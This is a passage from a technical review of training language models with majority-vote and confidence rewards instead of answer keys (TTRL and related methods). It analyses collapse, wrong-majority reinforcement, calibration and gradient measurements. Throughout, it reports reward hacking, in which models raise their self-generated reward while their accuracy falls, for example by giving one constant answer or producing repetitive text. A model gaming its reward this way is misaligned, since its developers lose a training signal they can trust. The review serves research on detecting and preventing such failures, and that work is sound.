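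Early in the run, training with the consensus reward matched or beat training with a gold reward on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The consensus reward then kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy both fell, which meets Moya and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

He and colleagues then varied one setting at a time.

| Setting | Values | Effect on training with the consensus reward |
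|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.6 and 0.8 soon made the labels unstable; 1.2 lasted longer but reached a lower peak |
| Questions per update (mini-batch size) | 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 1 collapsed within 20 steps; 64 was the most stable |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0, 0.005 | The penalty delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |
| Rollouts per question | 4, 8, 16, 32 | 32 collapsed within 180 steps and 16 within 220; 4 and 8 lasted the full pass |

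Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline, including those for four other rewards based on the model's own confidence. Even runs with the most stable settings collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps.

The mini-batch comparison changes both the number of updates and how outdated the votes are. The training program makes one update per round of sampling with a mini-batch of 64, but 64 updates from the same rollouts with a mini-batch of 1, so the later updates rely on votes from an increasingly outdated model. He and colleagues attribute the result to the outdated votes. But 20 steps with a mini-batch of 1 contain 1,280 updates, more than the most stable settings made in 1,000 steps, so the number of updates could explain much of the difference.

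The rollout result is consistent with the analysis by Wang and colleagues, but that analysis alone does not predict an earlier collapse, because extra votes strengthen correct majorities as well as wrong ones. A developer who adds rollouts to make labels more reliable can still expect the decline to start sooner, at least with a model like this one.

According to He and colleagues, the model's prior (how well its initial confidence matches correctness) determines when collapse happens, not engineering choices. Their own sweep is hard to reconcile with this, because changing the settings for one model on one dataset moved collapse from under 20 steps to around 1,000.

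### Collapse steps of seven starting models

The starting model also matters. He et al. trained seven models with the same default settings and recorded the step at which reward accuracy fell below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. They compared this step with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 after one pass of gold-reward training on DAPO. They also measured the gap between pass@256 and pass@1 before training, a common estimate of how much reinforcement learning could improve a model.

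| Starting model | Collapse step | Gain from gold-reward training (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Reward accuracy can fall below 1% only when almost all rollouts agree on a wrong answer to almost every question, because varied errors keep it higher. The collapse step therefore marks the end of the process, and test accuracy may have peaked much earlier.

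Models that collapsed later gained more from gold-reward training. The rank correlation is 0.99, compared with 0.85 for the pass@256 gap, but seven models are too few to conclude much from that difference. The correlation still suggests that the models best suited to training with correct answers can also train longest without them before collapsing.

He and colleagues propose the collapse step as a low-compute way to choose a starting model. Using a mini-batch of 1 to speed up the collapse, they measured the step for all seven models with 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for the gold-reward runs. Measuring the collapse step as they define it requires an answer key, because it depends on reward accuracy, although they describe it as needing no correct answers.

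The point of collapse may also vary between runs. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed at step 160 in this comparison, but in another set of runs in the same paper its consensus reward stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for a full pass through the training data, with no sign of collapse. The effect of model size is also unclear, since Qwen3-8B-Base outlasted Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which outlasted the 4-billion-parameter version.

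Fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning seems to help. The reward accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model trained on the reasoning of a much stronger one, stayed above 80% throughout a training pass in which that of Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to near zero by step 200. A fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B improved for a while before it collapsed, whereas the base version failed by step 40.

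### Other models and subjects

Some models never show the early gain. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models on mathematics, science and puzzles about graphs. For each model, they excluded questions that it had solved in all or none of 16 attempts. The consensus runs used 1,024 of the remaining questions. For each question, they took the majority answer from 16 rollouts and trained on the first eight.

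Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised for mathematics, showed lasting improvement. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics even as its consensus reward rose. The paper is slightly inconsistent about Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which improved on both mathematics and science according to the main text, but was stable only on mathematics according to the appendix.

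Rahman and colleagues connect these differences to how quickly a model reaches its maximum training reward. In a separate test, they trained each model on just eight questions with a gold reward. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps to reach 99% of its maximum reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct took 55. Llama learned the eight answers fastest but improved least on new questions. Another language model judged that Llama's reasoning supported its correct answers less often. Rahman and colleagues conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

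The researchers tested this explanation by changing how the model was prepared. They fine-tuned one copy of the base Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems with full reasoning and another on the same problems with only the final solutions. Training with a consensus reward then produced modest gains in the copy fine-tuned on full reasoning, and much larger gains if the model had first been trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. The copy fine-tuned on solutions alone did not improve under the consensus reward, even with the extra training text.

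This is better evidence than a comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways, because here the architecture and the problems stayed the same. It supports the view of He and colleagues that a model's preparation affects whether agreement is a useful reward. It doesn't show that a well-prepared model can continue indefinitely, since the study's standard run lasted only 496 updates.

Gold-reward training on those eight questions raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 29.7 points, about as much as training on 2,048 questions had by the same step. A developer who has 170 labelled questions for deciding when to stop might therefore do as well by training on them directly, at least with a model this well prepared.

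### Evidence from programming

There is little evidence on consensus rewards for code, because it is hard to tell whether two differently written programs agree. For this reason, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) left out majority voting and instead tested four rewards for confidence, such as one for low uncertainty about each token. The results are only indirect evidence about consensus rewards, relevant because the model's own preferences determine its reward in both cases.

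One study trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems and tested it on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. With a reward from real test cases, accuracy reached 15.4% at step 100. The best of four confidence rewards did better at first, reaching 16.6% at step 30, but all four then levelled off or declined. Accuracy under the worst had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Under the confidence rewards, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, compared with about 5,300 under the test-case reward.

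He and colleagues had found that the same model remained stable on mathematics for a full pass through the data with a consensus reward. This contrast is only weak evidence that confidence rewards are more dangerous than consensus rewards, because the subject, the data and the number of rollouts also changed. But the type of reward probably explains part of the difference. When He and colleagues compared the rewards directly on mathematics, performance declined more slowly with majority voting than with three of the four confidence rewards they tested.

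Jin and colleagues also tested whether later training with test cases could reverse the decline. They took models from different points in a run with one confidence reward and trained each for 40 steps with test cases. The model from step 50 reached 15.1%, close to the 15.4% reached by training with test cases from the start, while the model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. For two other confidence rewards, the results from steps 50 and 105 differed by less than half a point, so stopping late does not always do lasting harm.

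### What the runs reveal about the cause

A training log can show when accuracy fell and what else changed at the time, but not which change caused the fall. In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, the consensus reward and the KL divergence jumped together as accuracy dropped. Either wrong-majority reinforcement on many questions or constant-answer collapse could produce that pattern. In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues still described the conditions under which label-free training works as unsettled.

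Experiments that change one part of the process are more informative, although most also change other things. Shafayat and colleagues, for example, trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, choosing questions either by how often the starting model answered correctly or by how large its majority was. The second method needs no reference answers. Both versions avoided collapse over three passes (about 1,090 steps) and reached accuracy comparable to that of gold-reward training on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base also stayed stable on the easy questions.

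Easy questions have fewer wrong majorities, which could explain the result. Another possible explanation is that they produce less disagreement, which leaves the updates little to change. In the version selected by correctness, the consensus reward quickly rose to around 0.9, so most rollouts already agreed. Shafayat and colleagues lean towards this second explanation and warn that collapse might still occur with longer training.

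In a more direct test, Shafayat and colleagues recorded the starting model's majority answers once and trained on them as fixed labels. These labels included all the starting model's wrong majorities, but training was much more stable than with continually updated votes, and accuracy was comparable. Wrong initial votes were therefore not enough to cause the collapse, and updating the votes probably contributed to it.

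Rahman and colleagues found support for this when they replaced some correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, the mistake a wrong majority would make, and kept these labels fixed. On mathematics and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models did worse once half the labels were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

Fixed labels do not guarantee stability. In the experiment described earlier, He and colleagues made 1,024 updates with fixed labels, and test accuracy fell to zero. But they also reused the original rollouts for every update, whereas Shafayat and colleagues continued to sample new ones. Together, these experiments suggest that stability depends on fresh rollouts as well as fixed labels, though no one has yet varied the two separately in the same setting.

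### Small training sets and the claim that collapse is inevitable

He and colleagues write that their settings differed "only in when rather than whether collapse occurs". They suggest that the decline may be a fundamental limitation of rewards that come from the model itself. They also report the clearest exceptions to this pattern.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on random subsets of DAPO for exactly 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Smaller subsets therefore came round more often.

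| Questions in the training set | Passes through the set | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 38 | Reward hacking |
| 2,048 | 9 | Reward hacking |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Reward hacking |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Reward hacking |

They repeated the three smallest cases with different random seeds. Training collapsed in every run on 512 questions and in none on 32. In a separate run on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

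He et al. propose that this stability comes from the small training set, which lets the model learn an answer to each question without changing how it responds in general. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 questions had a KL divergence of 0.057 from its starting point, about half that of the model trained on 512. Shafayat et al. suggest that the model's sampled answers to each question eventually all agree, and unanimous groups produce no updates. The KL measurement fits both explanations, since a model that receives no updates also stops moving away from its starting point.

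How often the model trains on each question probably matters. With 32 questions, it trains on all of them at every step and can settle on a separate answer for each. With 16,384 questions, it sees most of them only once, so it can raise its reward on the next question only through habits that carry over from previous ones, such as doing better mathematics or giving the same answer to everything. This would explain why collapse can begin before the model has seen any question twice, but no one has tested it directly.

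The boundary between 128 and 512 questions probably does not apply generally. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B stayed stable on 1,024 mathematics questions in the study by Rahman and colleagues, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed no decline over ten passes through 919 AIME problems. But when Jin and colleagues trained on the 279 problems of one version of LiveCodeBench, confidence rewards still led to a decline, though a slower one than on the full training set.

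Finite runs can't prove that collapse is inevitable or that a stable model will remain stable. It is reasonable to expect stability on the smallest training sets, because the disagreement runs out. But most models trained for long enough on large, varied sets with continually updated votes eventually declined, and no setting that He and colleagues tried on DAPO reliably prevented this. A developer planning a long run on thousands of unlabelled questions should therefore expect a decline.

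A stable run can still make a model more certain of wrong answers. He and colleagues selected 32 questions on which the most common of 64 sampled answers was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes, then trained on them for 200 steps. At the start, one or two of the votes in each step happened to be correct. After step 100, none were correct, and agreement was still growing. The model did not collapse, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose slightly. The wrong answers matter less if the 32 questions are only practice material than in test-time training, where the training questions are the ones the developer wants answered.

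## Inspecting labels and outputs during training

To tell constant-answer collapse from wrong-majority reinforcement, researchers can read the outputs and compare the majority answers with an answer key withheld from training.

### Outputs after a collapse

Constant-answer collapse is easy to recognise by comparing a model's answers to a few different questions. In the run that Shafayat and colleagues inspected, the model produced near-random tokens followed by the same answer each time. The near-random tokens did not lower its reward, because a consensus reward depends only on the final answer.

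Rewards for confidence act on the text itself and change it in different ways than consensus rewards do. He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses shorter, since every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards for low entropy (low uncertainty about each next token) made the model repeat itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting had neither effect within one pass through the data, so watching only for shorter or repetitive responses could miss the decline under a consensus reward.

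Multiple-choice scores can also suggest that a model is giving the same answer to every question. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with TTRL on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. Accuracy fell from 39.5% to 10.9%, which is roughly what a model would score by choosing the same letter every time. The score alone can't confirm that the model did this, because a model that gave unreadable answers to most questions could score just as low.

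### How often the majority is wrong

Wrong majorities are common on hard questions even before training starts. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that their share rises sharply with difficulty. In its results for plain majority voting with 16 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the majority answer was wrong on about 35% of MATH-500, 51% of AMC and 81% of AIME 2024.

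*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about correcting the rewards with a separately trained checker, includes an audit that shows one of these mistakes. The problem is to find the smallest integer in the domain of √(x − 1)/(x − 2). The answer is 1, since x must be at least 1 and cannot be 2, but a common mistake gives 3. After training with TTRL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered 3 in all 32 samples.

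Training a model on one question at a time rarely corrects its answer. In 25 such runs by He and colleagues, the greedy answer went from wrong to right in two and from right to wrong in one. The result depended on the sample with the highest reward. In the two runs that improved, this sample was usually correct even though the greedy answer was initially wrong. In the run that got worse, it alternated between correct and wrong.

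These runs rewarded low entropy instead of agreement, which limits the comparison. An entropy reward can score a single correct sample highest if the model generates it with enough confidence, whereas a consensus reward favors the correct answer only if it wins the vote.

He and colleagues then trained the model, again one problem at a time, on six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two unseen problems nevertheless changed from wrong to right. But its answers to the same two problems had also improved when it trained on them directly. These problems may have been so easy to correct that almost any training that made the model more decisive would have corrected them.

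Wang and colleagues recorded a much worse outcome with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Although the majority answers were nearly all wrong throughout training, the average share of votes for the majority answer rose until it approached 1. Accuracy fell to zero, but it was only 0.8% before training. The average vote share doesn't show whether the model settled on 30 different wrong answers or on the same wrong answer for every problem.

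### Why reward accuracy can look healthy

On hard questions, the zeros that inflate reward accuracy can hide the fact that most of the positive rewards are wrong.

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to each of two questions. On question A, a wrong answer wins with four votes, the correct answer gets one, and the other 27 solutions are spread over other wrong answers. On question B, the correct answer wins with three votes, and the other 29 solutions are spread over other answers.

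| | Question A | Question B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rewarded | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong, rewarded | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Wrong, not rewarded | 27 | 29 | 56 |
| Correct, not rewarded | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward accuracy | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Share of positive rewards that are correct | 0% | 100% | 43% |

Overall reward accuracy is 92%, but four of the seven positive rewards go to wrong answers. GRPO gives positive rewards a lot of weight here because few rollouts in each group receive one. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of 2.65 on question A and 3.11 on question B. Wrong answers therefore receive about 53% of the total positive advantage.

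Reward accuracy can fall as the model becomes more consistent, even if the labels don't change. If all 32 rollouts on each question eventually gave that question's original majority answer, reward accuracy would fall from 92% to 50%, because the scattered wrong answers that had correctly earned zero would be gone. This probably explains part of the fall in reward accuracy that He and colleagues observed on DAPO, where the consensus reward was rising at the same time, but it cannot explain the fall in test accuracy.

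### Counting the wrong rewards

Shen and colleagues made this kind of count for whole training runs. In their terms, a false positive is a wrong response that earns a reward, and a false negative is a correct response that earns none. In their main audit, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with TTRL on 370 MATH-500 questions for 90 updates, with 32 questions per update and 32 responses per question. They also audited two 120-update runs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

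| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, rewarded | 56,183 | 69,295 | 15,710 |
| Wrong, rewarded | 4,363 | 27,737 | 14,571 |
| Wrong, not rewarded | 30,498 | 20,284 | 7,898 |
| Correct, not rewarded | 1,116 | 1,084 | 221 |
| Reward accuracy | 94% | 76% | 61% |
| Share of positive rewards that are wrong | 7% | 29% | 48% |

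In the Qwen run, false positives made up 82% of all reward errors during the last 15 updates, but about 93% of the positive rewards over the whole run were right.

The majority-vote reward also helps explain why false positives outnumber false negatives. Reward errors occur only when the majority answer is wrong. Every vote for that answer is then a false positive, and every vote for the correct answer is a false negative. The majority answer has at least as many votes as the correct one, so false positives make up at least half of the errors in any run.

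The ratio is more informative because it measures how far behind the correct answer was. At 82%, wrong winners received about 4.6 votes for every vote for the correct answer. Across the Llama run on AMC, the ratio was about 66 to 1. When that model's majority was wrong, the correct answer had almost disappeared from the samples, so a better vote-counting rule could have recovered very little.

The errors did little damage in the Qwen run. Reward accuracy was 94.7% in the first 15 updates and 94.2% in the last 15. The average accuracy of a single answer rose from 21.9% to 69.6%, 1.3 points below the result of training on the same questions with a gold reward.

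The Llama run on AMC ended very differently, although accuracy also rose, from 12.4% to 49.5%. After training, at least one of 32 samples was correct on 20 of the 40 questions. These figures imply that the model was right about 99% of the time on those 20 questions and never on the rest. Training with a gold reward reached 88.2% accuracy, with at least one correct sample on 38 questions. Some of that advantage may come from memorising the supplied answers, but the consensus reward still left many learnable questions unsolved.

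### The correct-answer extinction window

Average accuracy can rise even as a model stops producing correct answers to some questions. In another run by Shen and colleagues, before training, Qwen3-1.7B gave at least one correct answer in 32 samples on 36 of the 40 AMC questions. After training, it did so on only 31, although its single-answer accuracy had risen by ten points. The majority answer was correct on 27 questions before training and 26 after, so most of the improvement came from answering more consistently.

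In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual questions to find out when such losses occur, comparing each question's accuracy at the start and end of TTRL training. Across three models on AIME 2025 and MATH-500, 44.5% of questions were solvable at the start and remained so, 21.6% fell into a category they call degraded, and only 0.7% were newly learned.

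The models behind these averages differed widely. On MATH-500, the degraded share was 53.8% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B already answered 74.4% of the questions reliably before training, so the vote mostly reinforced correct answers.

Lin and colleagues emphasise that degraded questions outnumber learned ones by 31 to 1, but the comparison is somewhat lopsided. They describe learning as going from being unable to solve a question to solving it, which excludes large improvements on questions the model already solved sometimes. They describe degradation both as a drop in accuracy and as a change from correct to incorrect, and the two can be very different. Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 with labels from its own samples, and their model kept or recovered about 90% of the questions on which its first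 majority answer had been correct. A loss of about a tenth is still substantial, but much smaller than 53.8%.

The extinction window is the early part of training in which the correct answer still wins some votes or survives as a sizeable minority, before training suppresses it. To detect the window without an answer key, Lin and colleagues use the flip rate. For one question at step t, this is

FR_t = (1/W) · Σ 1[y_s ≠ y_(s−1)], summed over the last W steps

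where y_s is the majority answer at step s, and the bracket equals 1 if the answer changed and 0 if it did not. With W = 10, a question whose majority answer changed three times in the last ten steps has a flip rate of 0.3.

The flip rate typically rises early, while several answers compete, and falls once one of them dominates. Lin and colleagues found that it fell before test accuracy visibly dropped. It stayed high for about the first third of training on MATH-500 and fell sooner on the harder AIME problems. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and in 3.3% after it fell.

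Lin and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that this model got wrong or answered less accurately by the end of training. The correct answer won nearly 58% of the early votes on these questions, but almost none by the final third of training. Some decline was inevitable because they selected the questions by their final results. The timing of the decline is better evidence, and it suggests that an intervention would have to come early. They also report that once accuracy on a question had fallen, it rarely recovered.

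A falling flip rate is an ambiguous warning, though, because it falls in the same way when the model settles on the correct answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer to a question from the start, the flip rate for that question may never be high. Lin and colleagues find the window most useful when initial accuracy is between 30% and 70%. Outside that range, there is usually too little competition between answers for the window to open.

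### An attempt to keep correct minorities alive

Lin and colleagues built a method called TTRL-Guard around the flip rate. It changes training in three ways.

Lin and colleagues' method reduces a question's weight while its majority answer keeps changing. They write this as a smaller reward, but multiplying every reward in a group by the same number doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because the standard deviation GRPO divides by shrinks by the same factor. The reduction works because their final formula also multiplies the question's training loss by the weight.

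During the same period, the method gives some credit to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the price example, the correct answer, 96, had two of the eight votes and would just qualify. TTRL normally uses 64 votes, so a correct answer with 15 votes would get no credit, while a wrong minority answer with 16 would get some.

Once a formerly contested question has a strong majority answer, the method randomly skips some of its updates, for up to a quarter of the questions in each step. This is meant to stop training from reinforcing a false consensus, but it can also skip questions whose majority answer is correct. Skipping those probably does little harm, because the model already answers them consistently.

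The table gives pass@1 averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3% | 42.3% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3% | 57.6% | 59.7% |

TTRL-Guard also reduced the share of degraded questions for the Llama model from 60.2% to 28.0%, which suggests that it protects some correct answers.

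The accuracy gains are harder to judge. Lin and colleagues lead with a 54% relative improvement on AIME 2025, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. The set has 30 problems, so the difference is about two and a half problems. On the Llama model, SCOPE, an earlier method that weights votes by the model's confidence, averaged 29.6%, slightly better than TTRL-Guard.

The TTRL baseline also varies between papers. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues report 52.1% with TTRL and 57.3% with TTRL-Guard. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports 61.6% for ordinary TTRL with the same model and questions. Some of TTRL-Guard's advantage on that benchmark may therefore come from an unusually weak baseline. Overall, TTRL-Guard looks like a modest improvement.

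### What training on votes does to calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. The share of votes for the majority answer is one measure of confidence. Since a consensus reward raises this share, it should tend to make a model overconfident on questions where the majority answer is wrong.

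*From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tracked the vote share of Qwen2.5-7B during training on AIME 2024. The vote share rose much faster with majority-vote labels than with true answers. With majority-vote labels, accuracy levelled off at around step 125, after the vote share had reached its ceiling, and finished at 22.1%, compared with 62.7% with true answers. As with Llama on AMC, the 62.7% may include memorised answers, since the model was trained and tested on the same 30 problems.

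Yang and colleagues also measured confidence from the model's token probabilities. When they trained Qwen3-8B on AMC, the whole distribution of confidence scores shifted upwards until around step 100. Rising confidence is harmless if accuracy rises equally, so testing calibration requires comparing the two.

Counts from Shen and colleagues allow a rough comparison of vote share with accuracy. In the Llama run on AMC, 79% of responses agreed with their group's majority answer, but only 52% of those were correct. In the Qwen run on MATH-500, 66% agreed and 93% of those were correct. The Llama model was therefore heavily overconfident and the Qwen model underconfident, even though both trained on their own votes. These figures cover entire runs, so they do not show how calibration changed during training.

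Overconfidence on wrong answers also makes the errors harder to find. Before training, a user can take a narrow vote as a sign that an answer is doubtful. By the end of training, all 32 samples for the domain question from MATH-500 gave the same wrong answer, so that sign was gone.

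## Gradient measurements: why wrong votes often do little harm at first

Wilson and colleagues argue that a wrong label has little effect on its own question, because the model learns from a whole batch of questions at once. On their account, wrong labels do serious damage only if their errors push the model in a common direction. They present the strongest evidence against the simplest explanation of collapse, which is that successive wrong majorities gradually make the model surer of wrong answers until accuracy falls.

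### Each question moves with the batch

A gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, describing the small change that would increase the probability of a piece of text fastest. GRPO multiplies each rollout's gradient by its advantage and adds up the results over all rollouts and questions in the batch. It then moves the parameters one step in the direction of the total.

A training step on one question also changes the model's answers to others, which the question-by-question theorem ignores. Wilson and colleagues measured this effect on eight questions with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Moving the model slightly along a question's own gradient changed the output for that question 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as moving it along a different question's gradient.

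In a batch, the other questions' gradients together therefore outweigh a question's own gradient. The table shows how much of the change in a question's output came from its own gradient.

| Questions in the batch | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.8% | 3.4% | 29.7% |
| 16 | 3.4% | 0.9% | 25.7% |
| 64 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 0.83% |
| 128 | 0.13% | 0.09% | not measured |

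The share is below 1% for all three models only with 64 or more questions per step. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so a wrong label could still matter to its own question, at least for the Llama model.

The first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base contained 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the consensus update would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of them. In the price example, the vote rewards the wrong answer, 100, but the model could still become more likely to give the correct answer, 96, because correct votes on other questions reinforce careful calculation.

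This helps explain how majority answers can change from wrong to right during training. Wilson and colleagues tested the model on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in its training data. The starting model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of consensus training, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66 (20%), while resampling alone would change about 7%. Only three of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

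### Comparing the consensus and gold updates

To see whether wrong votes turn the whole update in a different direction, Wilson and colleagues computed the consensus and gold updates from the same rollouts. The model's full gradient has 4 billion entries, one per parameter, so they compressed each rollout's gradient into a sketch of 65,536 numbers. The compression gives the entries random signs and sums them in random groups, which roughly preserves the angles between gradients. Changing the reward changes only the weight on each rollout, so they could compare many rewards using one set of sketches.

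They measured agreement with the cosine, which is 1 for two updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular updates and −1 for opposite ones. Even two gold updates from different questions are far from parallel, because most of each question's gradient is specific to that question. The researchers therefore split the questions at random into two halves, A and B, and calculated three cosines:

- X compares the consensus update on A with the gold update on B.
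- Y compares the gold updates on A and B.
- Z compares the consensus updates on A and B.

If X is as high as Y, the consensus update agrees with gold as well as gold agrees with itself. The corrected cosine, X / √(YZ), removes the noise from using a limited number of questions. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, so the corrected cosine was about 1.00. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1.

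| Model before training | Questions | Gold with gold (Y) | Consensus with gold (X) | Corrected cosine (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 636 | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 164 | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 151 | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 247 | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
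| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 208 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

The table leaves out questions on which every rollout earned the same gold reward, since these have no gold gradient to compare with. For Qwen3-4B-Base, that removes 92 of 256 questions. If all 16 rollouts are correct, they also agree, so the consensus reward has no effect either. The omitted questions that still affect consensus training are those on which no rollout was correct, and they include some of the worst cases for voting.

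When Wilson and colleagues put these questions back, the corrected cosine was 0.985 (interval 0.940 to 1.073), and the consensus update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update. Votes on questions the model cannot solve therefore change the model a good deal, but their errors seem to cancel across questions.

### Shrinkage and misdirection

Wilson and colleagues split the consensus update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

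G_consensus = (1 − β) · G_gold + E

Here β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the gold update that consensus training loses. Misdirection, R, is the length of the perpendicular part E divided by the length of the gold update. Misdirection changes what the model learns, whereas shrinkage only shortens the step, much like a lower learning rate.

Random reward errors mainly shrink the update. If each gold reward flips independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times the gold update. With 20% of rewards flipped, the model still moves in the right direction on average, but only 60% as far.

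For wrong majority votes, misdirection depends on whether the errors resemble one another:

R² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

In this formula, ε is the share of questions with a wrong majority, and B is the number of questions in the batch. The typical size of the errors is s_e, and that of the gold gradients is s_g. The coherence of the errors, ρ_e, measures how closely errors on different questions align on average, and ρ_g is the same measure for the gold gradients.

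Incoherent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of questions, while the sum of gradients that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to that number. The next table applies the formula to a batch in which half the majority answers are wrong, errors and gold gradients are equally large, and the gold coherence is 0.02, assuming no shrinkage.

| Questions in the batch | Cosine with gold if errors are incoherent (ρ_e = 0) | Cosine with gold if errors are as coherent as gold (ρ_e = 0.02) |
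|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Larger batches remove incoherent errors even when half the votes are wrong, but they cannot remove a shared error.

Before training, the errors of Qwen3-4B-Base looked incoherent. Their average alignment was between 0.0002 and 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. The average for gold gradients on questions with a correct majority was 0.022. Across three models, the shared part of the gold gradient outweighed the question-specific part in batches of more than about 37 to 66 questions.

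The errors remained incoherent at steps 10 and 20. On a fixed set of 256 questions, misdirection fell from 0.48 before training to 0.24 at step 20, and the uncorrected cosine with gold rose from 0.90 to 0.97. Misdirection was 0.62 on step 10's own batch. This exception is unexplained, but gold updates also agreed with one another unusually poorly at that step.

### Random mistakes and mistakes with a shared rule

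In the key control, Wilson and colleagues kept the error rate the same and changed only which labels were wrong. Using rollouts from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they flipped about 20% of the gold rewards, either at random or by a length rule that marked the longest correct solutions as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as correct. The corrected cosine was 1.01 for random flips and 0.29 for the length rule.

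| Reward | Share of rewards that differ from gold | Corrected cosine with gold |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Gold with random flips | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Gold with length-rule flips | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Gold with length-rule flips | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Gold with length-rule flips | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| Match with a randomly chosen rollout's answer | 18.9% | 0.961 |
| Match with the most confident answer | 23.3% | 0.975 |
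| INTUITOR, a reward for confidence | not applicable | 0.902 |
| INTUITOR, adjusted for response length | not applicable | 0.969 |
| Learned reward model | not applicable | 0.982 |
| Response length alone | not applicable | −0.415 |

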